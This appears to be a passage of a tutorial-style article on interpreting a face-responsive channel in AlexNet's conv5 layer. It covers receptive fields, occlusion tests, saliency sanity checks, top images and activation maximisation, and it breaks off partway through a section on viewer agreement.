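# Interpreting units that respond to faces in convolutional networks

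## A channel that lights up for faces, and what one might claim about it

A convolutional neural network is a program that recognises what is in a picture using layers of simple pattern-matching operations, whose settings are learned from labelled examples rather than chosen by a programmer. Inside such networks, researchers often find units, components small enough to study one at a time, that become active where a picture contains a face, even though "face" was not one of the training labels. Interpreting such a unit means working out what it responds to and how it affects the network's decisions. Researchers usually start by examining where in a picture the unit is active, which pictures activate it most, and what artificial pictures look like when a computer optimises them to activate it. These observations fall well short of showing that the unit is a face detector or that it represents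 faces, though it is easy to move from them to either claim.

An early and often repeated example is channel 151 in the fifth convolutional layer of a network examined in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015).

### From pixels to channels

That network is a near copy of AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced. Its input is an image of 227 by 227 pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue. The first layer runs a set of filters over this image. A filter is a small block of numbers, the weights, which here covers 11 by 11 pixels in all three colours. At each position the network multiplies every value under the filter by the weight that lies on it, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

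$$a = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_j w_j x_j\Big)$$

Here the $x_j$ are the values under the filter, the $w_j$ are its weights, $b$ is the constant, and $a$ is the activation at that position. Suppose a filter has positive weights on its left half, equally large negative weights on its right half, and a constant of zero. On a blank wall the products cancel and the activation is zero. The activation is high where the image is bright on the left and dark on the right, so this filter responds to one kind of edge.

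The filter then moves four pixels along and the network repeats the sum with the same weights. In AlexNet this yields a grid of 55 by 55 activations, the activation map of one channel. The first layer has 96 filters and therefore 96 channels. Filters in the second layer compute the same kind of weighted sum over the first layer's grids, so they can respond to combinations of edges and colours, and later layers build on those combinations. Between some of the layers a pooling step keeps only the strongest activation in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grids. The fifth convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 channels with maps of 13 by 13 cells. Three further layers, which have no spatial layout, turn the output of conv5 into 1,000 scores, one for each class, and a last step converts the scores into probabilities.

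Training sets the weights using ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. For each image, an algorithm compares the 1,000 probabilities with the correct label and shifts the network's 60 million parameters slightly to make the correct class more probable. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. No step assigns a meaning to a channel in the middle of the network, so whatever conv5 responds to is a by-product of getting the labels right.

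None of ImageNet's 1,000 labels is "face", but many of its photographs contain faces. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, annotated all 1.4 million images and found that only three classes are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), yet 17% of the images contain at least one face. In 106 classes, more than half the images do. This makes it less surprising that a network trained without a face label has a channel that responds to faces.

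In this literature, "neuron" can mean either a whole channel or a channel at a single position. Krizhevsky and colleagues count 500,000 neurons in AlexNet, which only makes sense if every position of every channel counts separately, since the five convolutional layers have just 1,376 channels in total. Conv5 alone has 256 neurons if each channel counts as one, and 43,264 if each position does. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on synthesising images that excite parts of a network, distinguishes the two in its notation, using layer[x,y,z] for a neuron at one position and layer[:,:,z] for a whole channel. For faces, the channel is the more natural thing to interpret, because the same filter runs at every position and a face can appear anywhere in the picture. "Unit" therefore means a whole channel here by default.

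### Channel 151

Yosinski and colleagues wrote a tool that displays a network's activations live while a person moves in front of a webcam. For conv5, it shows the 256 maps in a 16 by 16 grid of small grey pictures. Selecting a map enlarges it and displays three sets of nine images beside it. The first set contains synthetic images optimised to activate the channel strongly. The second contains the top images, which are the nine patches from the training set with the highest activation. The third shows the same nine patches with the parts responsible for the response highlighted.

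The top nine images for channel 151 are all human faces, but the channel also responded to a cat's face in front of the webcam and to lions' faces in a photograph. The authors call it a face detector and describe it as robust to changes in scale, pose, lighting and context. They write that a user can see this robustness by changing the scene in front of the camera or loading still pictures. This is a good demonstration, but they don't report how many faces the channel missed or how many images without faces activated it.

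Another channel in the same figure shows why such a count would be useful. Judging by its top nine images, channel 2 responds most strongly to dog faces, but it also responded to the flowers on a blanket. None of the top nine images contain flowers, so anyone who had looked only at those would have labeled the channel "dog faces".

The paper explains that a network without a face label might still have a face channel because faces "represent useful partial information for making a later classification decision". It mentions this only in passing and doesn't test it, for instance by switching the channel off to see which classifications suffer. The explanation is plausible, since Yang and colleagues found that 59% of the images in the clothing classes contain a face, against under 2% of the images of birds. Detecting a face therefore helps to predict the label.

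It is harder to say how much that information helps. Yang's team also trained several networks, including AlexNet, on images with the faces blurred or covered, and tested them on images treated the same way. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point, so the task as a whole evidently doesn't require human faces. The explanation could still be right, because a network that never sees a face may learn to rely on bodies and clothes instead, while a network with access to faces uses them. The blurring was also aimed at human faces, whereas channel 151 responds to cats and lions too, and ImageNet has classes for those.

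The paper's closing discussion is more careful than its captions. It notes that "not all features correspond to natural parts", so the network may divide up the world differently than people would expect. It leaves open whether such representations are confined to a single channel or spread across several.

Later writers have not always been as cautious. *Explaining decision of model from its prediction* (2021) describes the case and adds that the model can capture the face "as an important feature for the classification", though nobody had measured its importance for classification. In *Object Specific Deep Learning Feature and Its Application to Face Detection*, Hou, Shen and colleagues (2016) used the observation as the starting point for building a face detector. They compared the average activation of every conv5 channel inside and outside labelled faces in 1,000 photographs, and found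 channels that were clearly more active inside the face area. However, they had first retrained AlexNet to distinguish photographs with faces from the same photographs with the faces masked by noise. A face channel is to be expected in a network trained this way, so it is poor evidence about what a network learns when it isn't trained to recognise faces.

### Five claims

"Channel 151 is a face unit" can mean at least five things. They need different evidence, and they go roughly from weak to strong.

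1. It responded to these faces. The activation map next to the picture is enough to show this, with the reservation that one cell of the map takes in a large area of the image, so that even "to the face" is partly a reading. The claim covers the pictures somebody tried and no others.

2. It is face-selective: it responds more strongly to faces than to some set of comparison images. This takes two sets of labelled images and an average for each, and the comparison set has to be named. A channel may respond more to faces than to landscapes and no more to faces than to bare shoulders.

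3. It is a face detector: its activation separates images with faces from images without them, with few misses and few false alarms. Averages will not do here. One has to pick a threshold, run a large and varied set of images through the network, and count.

4. The network uses it as information about faces. No amount of recording can show this. Somebody has to intervene, for example by setting the channel to zero, and find that the network's output changes in a way that has to do with faces.

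5. It represents the concept "face". The everyday concept takes in profiles, drawings and half-hidden faces, and leaves out an orange with two dents in it. A unit would have to follow the concept across all such cases, and the rest of the network would have to draw on the unit accordingly. No single experiment settles that.

The third claim depends on what counts as "few". Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, concede that this is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the unit scores more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. A unit can be plainly selective and still fall short of this modest standard.

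Suppose an invented channel is tested on 10,000 images with ImageNet's share of faces, 1,700 with a face and 8,300 without. Its activation is about 10 on 30% of the face images and 10% of the others, and zero on the rest. Its average activation is therefore three times as high for face images (3 versus 1), and with this many images the difference could not be due to chance. Used as a face detector with a threshold just above zero, the channel detects 510 of the 1,700 face images, a recall of 30%. It also activates on 830 images without a face, so only 38% of the 1,340 images above the threshold show one, which is its precision. The channel fails both halves of the test that Gale and colleagues suggest. It might be responding to bare skin, for example. But if its nine highest activations happen to be on faces, its top nine images will look just like those of channel 151.

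Gale and colleagues found real units like this in AlexNet. Each was highly selective for one class when measured by average activation, but had a poor hit rate, a high false-alarm rate, or both.

For channel 151, the published evidence establishes the first claim and makes the second likely, although Yosinski and colleagues did not measure a comparison set. They make the third claim with the word "detector" and the fourth with the phrase "useful partial information". In the same sentence as that phrase, they write that the network learns to identify "these concepts", which leans towards the fifth. The responses to the cat and the lions are false alarms if the claim is about human faces, but hits if it is about faces of any kind, so whoever counts them has to decide which claim to test before looking at the results.

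The claims also don't strictly build on one another. A network could combine weak evidence from many channels, and so make good use of one that is a poor detector. A channel could also separate faces from everything else almost perfectly even if the later layers don't use it.

### Why a viewer tends to stop at "face"

People are biased towards seeing faces. Face pareidolia, which is seeing a face in something that is not one, such as an electrical outlet or a coffee stain, is fast and common in healthy adults. In *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020) paired 32 photographs of objects with illusory faces with 32 photographs of similar objects without them, and asked 20 people to rate from 0 to 10 how easily they could see a face. The illusory faces averaged 6.3, the matched objects 0.7, and real human faces almost 10. In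 recordings of brain activity, the signal that distinguished illusory faces from matched objects peaked about 160 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the same time as the first peak for real faces. They interpret this as a sign that human face detection is broad at first, accepting false alarms in order to miss few faces.

Artificial face detectors find faces in objects far less often than people do. In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) collected five thousand web images of objects in which people see faces and ran a leading face detector over them. When trained only on human faces, the detector reached an average precision (a score that combines recall and precision over all thresholds) of under 10%. Further training on images of this kind raised its score to 34%, so it was capable of doing better. What looks like a face to a viewer can therefore differ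 from what activates a network, and the viewer's impression of a picture is weak evidence about the unit.

Neither study looked at people interpreting units, so applying the findings to channel 151 is an inference, though not a big one. Synthetic images are often smeared and ambiguous, and two dark spots above a third may be enough for someone to see a face. The real faces in the top images cause a different problem. Each also contains skin, a rounded outline, a hairline and a pair of eyes, and the channel might be responding to any of these. Because "face" comes to mind first and fits all nine pictures, the person interpreting the channel has little reason to look for anything narrower. Usually nobody else checks the interpretation either. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review of the field, identifies this subjectivity as a major limitation of visualisation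 methods, since interpretations typically rest on visual inspection by the people who devised the method.

First interpretations like this can turn out to be wrong when examined further. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose synthetic image, with two eyes and a curved outline, suggests the top of a dog's head. Further synthetic images, made to differ from one another, included some without eyes, and fur texture turned out to be the better description. One of the dataset images that activated the unit showed a spoon. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, which catalogues the early features of another ImageNet network, describes a feature that correlates most strongly with a cat detector and appears to respond specifically to left-pointing whiskers.

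## Reading the activation map: how much of the image one bright cell covers

Each cell in channel 151's 13 by 13 activation map depends on far more of the photograph than the small square it covers when the map is laid over the picture. The area that can affect a cell's value is its receptive field, which is large in conv5. This matters even for the weakest of the five claims, that channel 151 responded to the faces it was shown. Seeing that the bright cells lie roughly where the face is may not be enough to support that claim.

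### From one cell back to the pixels

Two numbers describe how each layer relates to the image. One is the width $r_l$, in pixels, of the receptive field of a cell in layer $l$. The other is the stride $j_l$, the distance in pixels between the fields of two neighbouring cells. If the filter in layer $l$ is $k_l$ cells wide and moves $s_l$ cells at a time, then

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,j_{l-1}, \qquad j_l = j_{l-1}\,s_l$$

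A filter $k_l$ cells wide takes in $k_l - 1$ cells beyond the first, each $j_{l-1}$ pixels past the previous one, which gives the first equation. For the image, the width covered and the spacing between cells are both 1 pixel. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, work backwards from the last layer and get the same widths. Pooling steps count as layers here, since they also combine neighbouring cells.

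| Layer of AlexNet | Filter width $k$ | Step $s$ | Field $r$ (pixels) | Stride $j$ (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| pooling | 3 | 2 | 19 | 8 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 51 | 8 |
| pooling | 3 | 2 | 67 | 16 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 99 | 16 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 131 | 16 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 163 | 16 |

For a version of AlexNet, the software of Araujo and colleagues computes a receptive field of 195 pixels and a stride of 32. Adding a row to the table for the pooling step after conv5 gives the same values.

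A cell in the middle of a conv5 map can draw on 163 by 163 pixels of a 227 by 227 image, or 52% of its area. The fields of two adjacent cells share 147 of their 163 columns. A face 60 pixels wide spans fewer than four cells, and each of those cells has both eyes and the mouth inside its field, so the map can't show whether a channel is responding to the eyes or the mouth. It also can't cleanly separate the face from its surroundings. A field centred on the nose extends about 80 pixels in every direction, enough to include the hair, the collar and probably the shoulders. The channel could plausibly be responding to the shoulders instead of the face, because Yosinski and colleagues report channels in the same layer that seem to do so.

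Newer networks have even larger receptive fields. Araujo and colleagues calculate 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,311 for Inception v3, both wider than the images those networks normally take as input, so a cell in the last map can in principle depend on the whole image.

### The middle of the field counts most

The response of channel 151 moves with the face, which suggests that a cell depends much more on some parts of its receptive field than on others. A face 60 pixels square near the middle of the picture lies wholly inside the fields of about 40 cells, so if each cell depended equally on every part of its field, the map would be almost useless for locating anything.

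In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) introduced the term "effective receptive field" to describe how strongly each pixel influences the cell. This field follows a bell curve and takes up only a fraction of the theoretical field, because a pixel near the centre can reach the cell by more routes through the network than a pixel at the margin.

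The last three layers of the table show that the centre of the field has more routes to a conv5 cell than the edges do. The cell depends on a 7 by 7 block of cells from the pooling step before conv3. Along one dimension, the number of routes from each of the seven cells, through three filters of width 3, is 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central cell has 49 routes and a corner cell has one. Counted through all seven layers, the routes spread around the centre with a standard deviation of about 27 pixels in each direction. A little under half of them start in the central 53 by 53 pixels, about a tenth of the field.

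This count assumes that all weights are equal, but a trained channel's weights differ, and a particular channel could well depend on something off-centre, such as a neck below the face. Still, a bright cell is some evidence that whatever activated it lies near the centre of its field, give or take a few dozen pixels. That margin is about the size of the face in the example, so you can use the map to tell whether the channel responded to a face on the left or the right of the picture, but not whether it responded to the whole face or just the chin.

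### What enlarging the map adds

Few people look at the 169 numbers directly. Software usually stretches the grid to the size of the photograph, smooths it, colours it and lays it over the photograph, and each of these steps can make the match with a face look better than it is.

Suppose twelve cells, three across and four down, have the same high activation and all the others are zero. Stretching 13 cells over 227 pixels makes each cell about 17.5 pixels wide. If the software fills the gaps by linear interpolation and draws a contour at half the maximum, the contour is 52 pixels wide and 70 pixels tall, with rounded corners. The interpolation produces the rounding, so the contour looks like the outline of a head on a photograph even if the cells lie over a vase. Showing the map as plain squares avoids this false outline. The smoothing also adds no detail about the image. A point in the enlarged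 map can depend on four neighbouring cells, whose fields together cover 179 by 179 pixels, so the map's real resolution is slightly worse than that of a single cell.

The colours can also mislead, because many tools scale each map so that its own maximum gets the brightest colour. If the channel reaches 80 on a portrait and 2 on a landscape, both maps show an equally bright spot. The remedy is to use one scale for all images, for instance from zero to the channel's highest activation on a large dataset, and to print the peak value next to each map.

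With webcam video, researchers also choose which frame to show. One minute at 30 frames per second yields 1,800 maps, and the frame that ends up in a figure is likely to be one in which the bright patch lines up well with the face, even if nobody is being dishonest. Choosing the frames in advance, say every hundredth, prevents this selection.

AlexNet surrounds several of its grids with zeros (padding) so that filters can run up to the border. With the cells of a conv5 row numbered from 0 to 12, the field of cell $u$ runs from pixel $16u - 64$ to pixel $16u + 98$. The image's pixels run from 0 to 226, so only cells 4 to 8 in each direction have a field that fits inside it, which is 25 of the 169 cells in the map. A corner cell has real image in only 37% of its field, and padding fills the rest. Its activation is therefore not strictly comparable with that of a central cell, even though the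 filter is the same. Stretching the map over the image also shifts the outer cells towards the edge. The field of the outermost cell has its centre at pixel 17, but the stretched map draws that cell around pixel 8. This shift alone may make a face near the edge seem to miss the bright patch.

### Covering parts of the picture

To find out which pixels a response depends on, one can change them. The simplest version slides a grey square over the photograph and records, at each position $p$, how far the activation falls:

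$$d(p) = a(x) - a(x_p)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $x_p$ is the same picture with the square at position $p$, and $a$ is the activation of the cell that was brightest in the original. Tracking that one cell is better than taking the maximum of each new map. If the picture contains two faces and the square covers one, the maximum moves to the other, and the recorded fall is close to zero.

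A square 32 pixels wide, moved 8 pixels at a time, has 25 positions in each direction, so one picture takes 625 runs through the network, which is little computation for AlexNet. The resulting map shows how far the activation falls when the square covers each position. It has steps of 8 pixels instead of 16, and it comes from changing the image instead of from the geometry of the layers. If the activation falls sharply when the square covers the face and barely changes when it covers the collar and shoulders, the response to this picture did depend on the face, and the reservation about the first claim no longer applies to this picture.

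The size of the square can change which features appear to matter. Suppose the channel needs at least one visible eye. Covering either eye alone changes little, so the eyes look irrelevant on the map, even though covering both would stop the channel from responding. A larger square could cover both eyes and reveal this, but it would cover the nose as well. It helps to try several sizes, and to cover two places at once where redundancy seems likely.

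The square is also an object in its own right. It brings four sharp edges into the picture, and a dark one on a cheek may excite filters that respond to eyes, so the activation can even rise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that covered images become implausible outliers, unlike the photographs a network normally processes. In their own tests they filled the square from a blurred copy of the same photograph. If grey and blurred squares give the same map of falls, the edges are probably not responsible for it. (Whether the square also changes the network's classification is a different measurement, which bears on the fourth claim.)

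### Gradient and deconvolution maps

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) contrasts such "input modification" with methods that use the network's internal structure. The basic one is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the activation would change if each pixel changed very slightly. One backward pass from the chosen cell to the image computes the values for all pixels, whereas the sliding square needs hundreds of runs.

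Plain gradient maps are grainy and hard to read. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation give much cleaner pictures. They differ from the gradient only in how they pass the signal back through the steps where the network replaces negative totals with zero. Let $y$ be the total before that replacement and $R$ the signal arriving from the layer above. The gradient passes $R$ back where $y$ is positive, deconvolution passes it back where $R$ is positive regardless of $y$, and guided backpropagation requires both to be positive.

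| Total $y$ | Arriving signal $R$ | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The highlighted patches that Yosinski's tool displays beside channel 151 are deconvolution maps. *VisualBackProp* (2016) summarises the method as unpooling, rectification (the rule in the table) and filtering, repeated layer by layer. Unpooling puts each value back at the position that held the maximum when the network pooled that particular picture, so this step adds information about the picture to the map. The patches show crisp faces, but it is unclear how much of that detail comes from the channel.

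Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several methods of this kind with two checks. In the first, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the first layer, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the second, they shuffled all the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that explains what a network has learned should change greatly in both cases. They ran the checks on an ImageNet network, Inception v3, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

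Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a coarser method that weights the maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients, both passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. In the weight test, their maps hardly changed even when no learned weights remained. For an X-ray of a hand, the guided maps from a trained network and a network with random weights were nearly indistinguishable. Adebayo and colleagues also show that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produces very similar pictures.

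One of their results depended only on how they displayed the map. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients while the picture fades in from black, seemed to fail when they ignored the sign of the values, because the bird in the test picture remained visible after they had randomised many layers. When they kept the signs, the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. A colour scale that shows only the size of each value can therefore hide a complete change in the map.

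Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain where the clean pictures come from. Consider a small network with random filters $w$, and a patch $y$ of the image. About half of the filters give a positive total on this patch, and those filters resemble the patch slightly more than chance would have it. Their average contribution is

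$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\mathbf{1}(w\cdot y>0)\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights. The right-hand side points in the direction of the patch itself. Guided backpropagation adds up many such filters with positive coefficients only, so the random parts average out and the patch remains. The plain gradient adds them with positive and negative coefficients, which cancel, and the result is noise. Small filters help, because fewer of them suffice for a good average: for filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, a thousand or so bring the error below 0.1.

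Deconvolution does not select the active filters, so in the simplest random network it also gives noise. With a pooling step added, it no longer does, because pooling mostly selects positions with positive totals. Nie and colleagues found that both methods reproduced the photograph in fine detail in a randomly weighted VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet. In the trained VGG-16, they reproduced only part of it, because the learned filters removed patches such as plain background. The maps also stayed nearly the same when they were computed from a different class, or when an imperceptible change to a picture of a panda made the network classify it as a "busby". The gradient map changed clearly in both cases.

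These experiments start from class scores, so they need some adapting for channel 151, which is a hidden unit. Randomising the layers above conv5 would change nothing, because a map that starts at conv5 doesn't use them. The relevant check is to randomise conv5 and the layers below it. A second check is to compare the deconvolution map for channel 151 with the maps for several other active channels at the same cell. If all of them show a face, the face comes from the photograph. This is a real possibility, since Adebayo and colleagues mention an earlier finding by Mahendran and Vedaldi that some of these methods barely distinguish between neurons.

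Later work has made the verdict on guided backpropagation less clear. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of pictures biased the test. A typical ImageNet photograph has one object in the middle, and a map from a random network may highlight it because nothing else is there. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map was known. In one, each picture showed objects from two groups side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network was trained to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. Guided backpropagation, for example, highlighted the espresso in the trained network and both objects in the random one.

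Binder and colleagues object that a map scores better on these checks the more it changes, so a map of pure noise, which changes completely every time, gets an excellent score while explaining nothing. A faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomized, because pixels that don't affect the lower layers' output stay irrelevant whatever the upper layers compute. In their occlusion tests, guided backpropagation predicted the effect of covering parts of an image better than plain gradients did. They don't dispute that a map should depend on the model, and researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to its own maps.

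For channel 151, a crisp face in a deconvolution map is weak evidence because a partial copy of the photograph would look much the same. The evidence is stronger if the face disappears when the weights are random, if other channels give different pictures, and especially if covering the highlighted pixels lowers the activation. If the deconvolution map and the covering test disagree, the covering test is more direct evidence because it measures the activation after a change to the image.

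### White noise as a control

Another way to test a map is to give the network a picture with no objects in it. In the preprint *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) did this with the DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3 families of networks. These are vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and let every patch exchange information with every other, and they learn from images without labels. The picture was 448 by 448 pixels of white noise, with each pixel drawn independently.

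Lin and colleagues found spatial structure in the features of noise images, although independent pixels should produce none. They extracted the directions in which the patch features varied most, laid the values out on the patch grid and computed Moran's I, a statistic that approaches 1 when neighbouring patches have similar values. The leading directions formed coherent patterns, such as smooth waves across the whole image in DINOv3. Lin and colleagues then compared the responses to eight noise images to measure what share of the response recurred regardless of the noise. This share was 0.20 to 0.24 for DINO, 0.65 to 0.78 for DINOv2 and 0.95 to 0.96 for DINOv3.

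This strongly affected a downstream method, a standard procedure for finding the main object in an image. On 50 noise images that contained no object, the procedure returned the same box 46 times with a mid-sized DINOv2 model and all 50 times with the corresponding DINOv3 model. With DINO, the boxes were scattered.

None of these networks is convolutional, and the patterns are waves and gradients, not faces, despite the word "pareidolic" in the title, so the results are not evidence about AlexNet. But the control works for any map. It involves running noise through the same network, with the same enlargement and colour scale, to see what appears.

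For conv5, the noise test needs many images instead of one. Neighbouring cells share 90% of their columns, so that overlap alone would produce smooth patches and a high Moran's I on a single noise image. Averaging the maps of channel 151 over a hundred different noise images would show whether the channel prefers a particular location, for example because of padding at the borders. A bright cell over a face is not worth interpreting unless its activation exceeds the highest one in those hundred individual maps. Staying dark on noise is an easy test for a channel to pass, however, because white noise contains no skin, hairline or rounded outline that could have excited it.

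## Looking at top images and synthetic images: what they show and what viewers add

An activation map shows where in a photograph a channel is active, but not what the channel is responding to. To find that out, most people look at the top images and synthetic images that Yosinski's tool displays beside the map. These are images that activate the channel most strongly, and the viewer has to work out what they have in common.

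### Nine images out of more than a million

To find the top images, a program runs every image in the dataset through the network, records the highest value in the channel's map for each one, and keeps the few that score highest. Yosinski and colleagues keep nine, which is about 0.0007% of ImageNet's training set.

The nine top images for channel 151, all human faces, are strong evidence despite the small sample. Faces appear in 17% of ImageNet's images, so if the channel's strongest responses had nothing to do with faces, nine out of nine would occur about once in eight million tries ($0.17^9$). There is almost certainly some link between those responses and faces. However, a similar calculation would support a link to bare skin or to people in general about as well, and the nine images are evidence only about the channel's strongest responses.

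The top nine images for channel 2 of the same layer were all dog faces and gave no hint that the channel also responds to flowers. A modest difference in average activation can be enough to keep a second kind of image out of the top nine. For example, a dataset might contain 100,000 dog faces and 100,000 flowers, and a channel's activation might average 50 on the dogs and 40 on the flowers, with each group following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The nine highest activations would then lie above about 87. On average only 0.1 flowers would exceed that level, so the top nine would contain no flowers about nine times out of ten. Yet about one in four of all the images that activate the channel above 50 would be a flower.

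The solution is to also look at images that activate the channel less strongly. *Feature Visualization* describes this as a big advantage of datasets over synthetic images, since a dataset has examples at every level of activation. One could draw nine images at random from those that reach 90 to 100% of the channel's maximum, nine more from 70 to 80%, and so on down to 30%. For channel 2, flowers would presumably appear in one of the lower bands. For channel 151, the samples could show at what level human faces stop appearing and what replaces them, perhaps cats and lions, or shoulders. Users of Yosinski's tool can't check this because it shows only the top nine images.

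Looking further down the list of top images doesn't show whether a unit responds to the eyes or to the skin and hair around them, because a dataset contains only the combinations that occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* gives this as the main reason to synthesise images instead. Optimisation is meant to separate what causes a response from what tends to appear with the cause.

### Activation maximisation

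Activation maximisation uses the same gradient as the gradient maps, but instead of displaying it, the program uses it to change the picture. It goes like this:

1. Start with an image $x$ of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read off the unit's activation $a$.
3. Run one backward pass to get the gradient $\partial a/\partial x$ for all 154,587 numbers in the 227 by 227 colour image.
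4. Add a small multiple $\eta$ of the gradient to the image, which raises the activation.
5. Apply an operation $r$, the regulariser, which makes the image slightly more like a picture a person could read.
6. Go back to step 2, hundreds or thousands of times.

One round is the update

$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right)$$

For a channel, $a$ can be either the value of a single cell of the map or the average over all the cells. With a single cell, only the pixels in that cell's receptive field get any gradient. *Feature Visualization* usually uses the average.

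The simplest case is one filter in the first layer, with weights $w$. While its total is positive, the gradient is just $w$, so every round adds another copy of the filter to the image. With no regulariser the image grows without limit. If $r$ shrinks the image by a fraction $\theta$ in each round, the growth stops where the two effects balance:

$$x = (1-\theta)(x + \eta w) \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{(1-\theta)\,\eta}{\theta}\,w$$

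If a unit applies a single linear filter to the image, its synthetic image is a scaled copy of that filter. For example, if the filter responds to light on the left and dark on the right, the synthetic image is light on the left and dark on the right, so it shows exactly which pattern the unit responds to.

Without a regulariser, optimising an image to activate a conv5 unit produces what Yosinski and colleagues call "hacks": extreme pixel values, fine repeating patterns, and scattered copies of a motif with no overall structure. These images activate the unit strongly but don't look like anything recognisable. *Feature Visualization* attributes this partly to pooling and to filters that move several cells at a time, both of which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest another explanation. They found that the five first-layer edge filters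 for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five finest. To use the weak signals as well as the strong ones, later layers would need larger weights on the weak ones, and a backward pass through those weights would exaggerate fine detail.

They deal with this by using four regularisers, each aimed at a particular fault:

| Regulariser | What $r$ does in a round | What it suppresses |
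|---|---|---|
| Decay | multiplies the image by $1-\theta$ | a few extreme pixels dominating the picture |
| Blur | smooths the image slightly, usually every few rounds | fine repeating patterns |
| Clipping by size | sets the pixels closest to zero to exactly zero | faint patterns all over the background |
| Clipping by contribution | sets pixels to zero if they hardly affect $a$ | the same, but judged by effect instead of brightness |

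Computing the last regulariser exactly would require setting each pixel to zero in turn and running the network again each time. Zero here means the average ImageNet image, because the network subtracts that average from its input. Yosinski and colleagues instead use the gradient to estimate the effect of zeroing a pixel as $\left|\sum_c x_c\,\partial a/\partial x_c\right|$, where $c$ runs over the pixel's three colours.

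Yosinski and colleagues chose the strengths of their regularisers by drawing 300 random combinations, looking at the images each produced, and keeping four that gave recognisable pictures in different styles. One combines blur with setting half the pixels to zero, which leaves only a sparse outline. Another, with a very light decay and a blur every fourth round, produced all the pictures in their overview of the network's layers. They picked the images in the overview by hand, "to showcase the diversity and interpretability of the visualizations".

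The pictures are recognisable partly because people selected them for being recognisable, both when choosing among the 300 settings and when hand-picking images. I think the hand-picking is the more serious problem.

Picking single images by hand can explain why one channel's picture looks like a face and another's like a wheel, but the settings can't, because they are the same for every unit. Yosinski and colleagues also print one unselected image for every channel in all five convolutional layers, and these images are a good place to start when judging how typical channel 151 is.

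The synthetic images do sometimes add something. For channel 2 they partly show the response to flowers.

### Where the face in a synthetic image can come from

Any regulariser is an assumption, or prior, about what pictures look like. *Feature Visualization* arranges priors on a scale from weak to strong. Without a prior, the optimisation produces noise. Blurring removes the noise, but also real edges. Another approach shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes can build up. At the strong end, the optimisation uses a second model that has learned what photographs look like. The only stronger constraint is to use real images from the dataset.

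Gale and colleagues used a method from the strong end, in which a trained generator $G$ turns a list of 4,096 numbers $z$ into a realistic image. The optimisation changes $z$ instead of the pixels to find an image $G(z)$ that activates the unit strongly, so the search is limited to images the generator can produce.

A learned prior can make a unit seem more specific to faces than it is. A channel might respond to two dark spots on a pinkish background and to nothing else about faces. With a weak prior, the synthetic image for that channel might show two smudges on pink. A generator that has learned from photographs full of people has few ways to draw two dark spots on pink, and a face is probably the most natural, so it may well add a nose, a mouth and a hairline that have no effect on the channel's activation. *Feature Visualization* makes the general point that with a learned prior "it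 may be unclear what came from the model being visualized".

Even a method without a generator can add eyes. *Feature Visualization* produces several different images for one unit by adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them, and warns that this can make unrelated artefacts appear, "such as eyes". The technique is still worth using, since it helped to correct the mistaken "dog head" reading of a fur unit, but an eye in one of nine varied images is weak evidence that the unit responds to eyes.

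One way to separate the two sources is to synthesise images for channel 151 with several priors and see which features persist. Features that appear only with the generator should be attributed to the generator. Running the same optimisation on an untrained network is a further control. Covering or erasing the nose in the finished image and measuring the activation again also helps, as with a photograph.

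### What viewers agree on

Yosinski and colleagues report that one can nearly always use a set of synthetic images to guess which of the 1,000 classes an output unit represents. However, they had already seen the labels, and they didn't test other people. Gale and colleagues did test other people, on hidden units as well as output units.

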